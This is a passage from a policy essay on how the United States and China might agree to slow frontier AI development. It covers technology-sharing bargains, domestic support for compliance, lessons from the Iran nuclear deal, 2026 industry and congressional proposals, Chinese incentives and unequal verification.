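These benefits give China no reason to join if it would be denied them even as a member. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The controls may serve that aim, but Washington would then have to offer China another reason to join, or make some of the controls conditional.

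### Sharing technology with the follower

The leader could pay the follower to stay out of the race, but the follower might later be unable to make the leader keep paying. Suppose that racing costs the follower 2 and gives it a 40 percent chance of winning a prize worth 10. Racing is worth 2 to the follower, so it might accept annual payments of 3 to stop. A year later, the leader is further ahead and the follower's chance has fallen to 15 percent. Racing would now cost the follower more than it could expect to win, so its threat to resume racing is no longer credible and the leader can stop paying. A follower that foresees this may refuse the offer and race at once.

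*The IAEA Solution*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, analyses a different bargain, in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Those discoveries keep the follower capable enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its promise. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and checks that they do not divert it to weapons.

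According to the paper, such a bargain can enforce itself even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly. But when the rewards of leading are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A plausible reason is that a distant follower can't threaten the leader, while a close one might use the shared knowledge to overtake it.

AI makes this balance difficult because the same knowledge often has several uses. A method that makes medical models cheaper to train may also make military ones cheaper. Sharing could also turn a safe gap between the two countries into a dangerously small one, since in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* the temptation to race is greatest when the follower is slightly behind. The United States could more safely offer finished applications, such as drug-discovery services. But the bargain depends on China keeping its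 ability to race, and services that the United States could switch off would do little to preserve that ability. China's own research and chip industry may do more to preserve it than anything the United States shares.

### Groups that want a government to comply

Governments also answer to people at home, who may gain or lose from a treaty. *Why Comply?* (Dai, 2005) treats compliance as the result of a contest between groups that benefit from it and groups that would benefit from a breach. A group's influence depends on how many votes it can sway and how much it knows about what the government is doing. Treaty bodies can help supporters of compliance by publishing information that those supporters could not easily collect themselves.

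A company that wants to exceed an AI training limit knows what it would gain, but the public may not know that the limit exists. Publishing inspection and test results would help correct this imbalance if enough voters cared about them.

Simmons studied human rights treaties in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). Ratifying one puts the subject on the political agenda, gives citizens a legal argument to use in court and makes it easier for them to organise. Simmons found the largest improvements in rights in countries between stable democracy and stable autocracy. Citizens of stable democracies already had most of the rights, and citizens of stable autocracies had little chance to demand them. An AI treaty would lack an obvious group of plaintiffs, because someone whose risk of dying in a catastrophe rises by a fraction of a percent can't easily sue over it.

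### The Iran agreement

The United States' withdrawal from the Iran nuclear agreement shows that domestic groups sometimes do little to keep a country in an agreement. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers, including the United States and China, to limit its uranium enrichment and accept close inspection in return for sanctions relief. Although inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, President Trump left the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year, then began to exceed them. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, far above the agreed maximum of 3.67 percent.

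Few Americans had a direct stake in keeping the agreement. Most American companies still could not trade with Iran. Boeing was an exception, with a contract to sell Iran 80 aircraft, but one company's orders could not outweigh the opposition in Congress. European companies had more to lose, but they had no votes in American elections. The agreement also lacked the two-thirds Senate majority that a treaty requires. President Obama had avoided a Senate vote, so the next president could abandon the agreement without asking Congress.

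Ratification would have helped only partly, since American presidents have also withdrawn from ratified treaties, such as those on anti-ballistic and intermediate-range missiles. A domestic law is harder to remove because Congress has to repeal it. The safest AI agreement would therefore have its main limits written into each country's law and would benefit industries that a later government would not want to harm.

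The prospect of a policy change can weaken an agreement before the change happens. Suppose, with the payoffs used earlier, that each year there is a one-in-four chance that a new American government will leave openly and both sides will race from then on. Even if neither side has cheated, China now has less future cooperation to lose by cheating. The minimum δ (the weight China gives to next year's payoff) at which it complies rises from 0.32 to 0.42. If a breakout is worth 5 instead of 3.2, the minimum rises from 0.63 to 0.83.

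### What employees and companies asked for in 2026

Some well-informed supporters of restraint work at American AI companies. On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including senior executives, published the statement "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They said that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

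These employees would be among the first to know about a breach, and their employers can't easily replace them. But many own shares that would lose value if their company fell behind. The statement also asked only for the ability to slow down, and some signatories may oppose using it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the signatories disagree among themselves.

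Companies have held back a little on their own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in at Hugging Face had forced his company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. Amodei also called for companies in democratic countries to coordinate on limits, and for those countries to seek coordination with authoritarian governments.

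In November Amodei proposed legislation that would require companies to assess risks, accept audits, admit embedded evaluators and wait before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or releases. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives the wait as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). The difference suggests how much more delay the company would accept if the law also bound its rivals.

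David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. He argues that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses that make many small, specialised models cannot. In September, he had also objected that companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down, according to Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*.

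The September objection is correct about short delays, which Anthropic has already imposed on itself. It is weaker for longer ones, because a company that waits alone falls behind its competitors. Amodei adds that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

The argument about fixed costs is stronger. If audits cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would hardly notice, but a small one might close. Congress could exempt small developers, but VandeHei and Allen report that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter. The problem affects how long a law would last, because companies that saw it as protection for Anthropic and OpenAI would lobby to repeal it, much as a group left out of a constitution has no reason to defend it.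 In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) favours regulation but doubts that Amodei should shape it, because Anthropic is currently winning the race.

An agreement might also need the support of chipmakers. Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have disagreed over China all year, according to a follow-up post by Parekh. An agreement that allowed more chip sales in return for inspections would give Nvidia a reason to defend it, but it would also raise the fear that the chips would help China catch up.

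### Turning promises into American law

In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. A White House body has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

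Members of Congress want to go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Democrats, whose leaders have called for AI legislation, take control of both houses in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). But President Trump could veto a bill (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*), and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him.

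Some pressure comes from U.S. states. In September, the lawmakers behind three laws on frontier AI published a letter through the New York State Assembly (2026) urging companies to coordinate their pace until safety research catches up. A state can bind companies that operate within its borders, but it can't make a treaty with China.

The power to block a model is the most useful part of these bills for an international agreement. Without that power, an American president could promise Beijing a limit but have no clear legal way to stop a company from exceeding it.

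### Chinese companies and officials

Beijing can bind its companies more quickly. Since 2023, Chinese developers have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many chatbots to the public. They also depend on the government for licences and, increasingly, for access to chips, so a company that openly defied a limit would risk its business.

Chinese companies might accept some limits. A company without enough advanced chips for the largest training runs gives up little if everyone is barred from them. A permanent cap would be less attractive, because it could preserve the American lead. Limits on research into efficient training would be even harder to accept, because companies with fewer chips rely on efficiency to compete. Many Chinese developers also publish their models for anyone to download, so rules against releasing powerful models would disrupt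 the way they attract users.

Officials' incentives also differ. National leaders might value stability and a recognised role in setting global rules. A local official who has attracted a large data centre may care more about investment and promotion, and could ignore a small breach or hide it from Beijing. An agreement would have to give such officials a reason to report breaches, or give inspectors a way to find breaches without local help.

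China has no competitive elections that could bring an opponent of the agreement to power, and in 2018 it removed the limit on presidential terms. A change of government is therefore less likely to end an agreement, but the same government could still reverse its policy. In December 2022, it abandoned most of its strict COVID-19 controls within weeks, after defending them for nearly three years. If it dropped an AI agreement as suddenly, Chinese courts and voters could do little to stop it.

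### Unequal openness

Outsiders can check American commitments more easily than Chinese ones, because reporters, courts and company filings reveal a lot about what American developers do. In November, Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely. Amodei's essay confirmed part of that reporting, including delays to new models. Chinese officials could read all of this without an inspection. Americans have far fewer independent sources inside Chinese companies.

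Equal inspections would therefore not give the two governments equal confidence. With the payoffs in Gan's model, an agreement deters cheating if a breach has at least a 32 percent chance of being discovered in time. Suppose that leaks alone would expose an American breach 20 percent of the time and a Chinese one 2 percent of the time. To reach 32 percent, inspectors would have to catch about 15 percent of the American breaches that did not leak, but about 30 percent of the Chinese ones. China would probably not accept twice as much scrutiny. The two sides could agree to equal inspections at the higher level, but American companies would then bear more costs and expose more secrets than their own government needed them to.

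Openness also lets China see how uncertain an American promise is. If a presidential candidate campaigns on leaving the agreement, Chinese leaders will know months before the election and can start preparing for a race. American leaders may get no warning of a similar change in Beijing.
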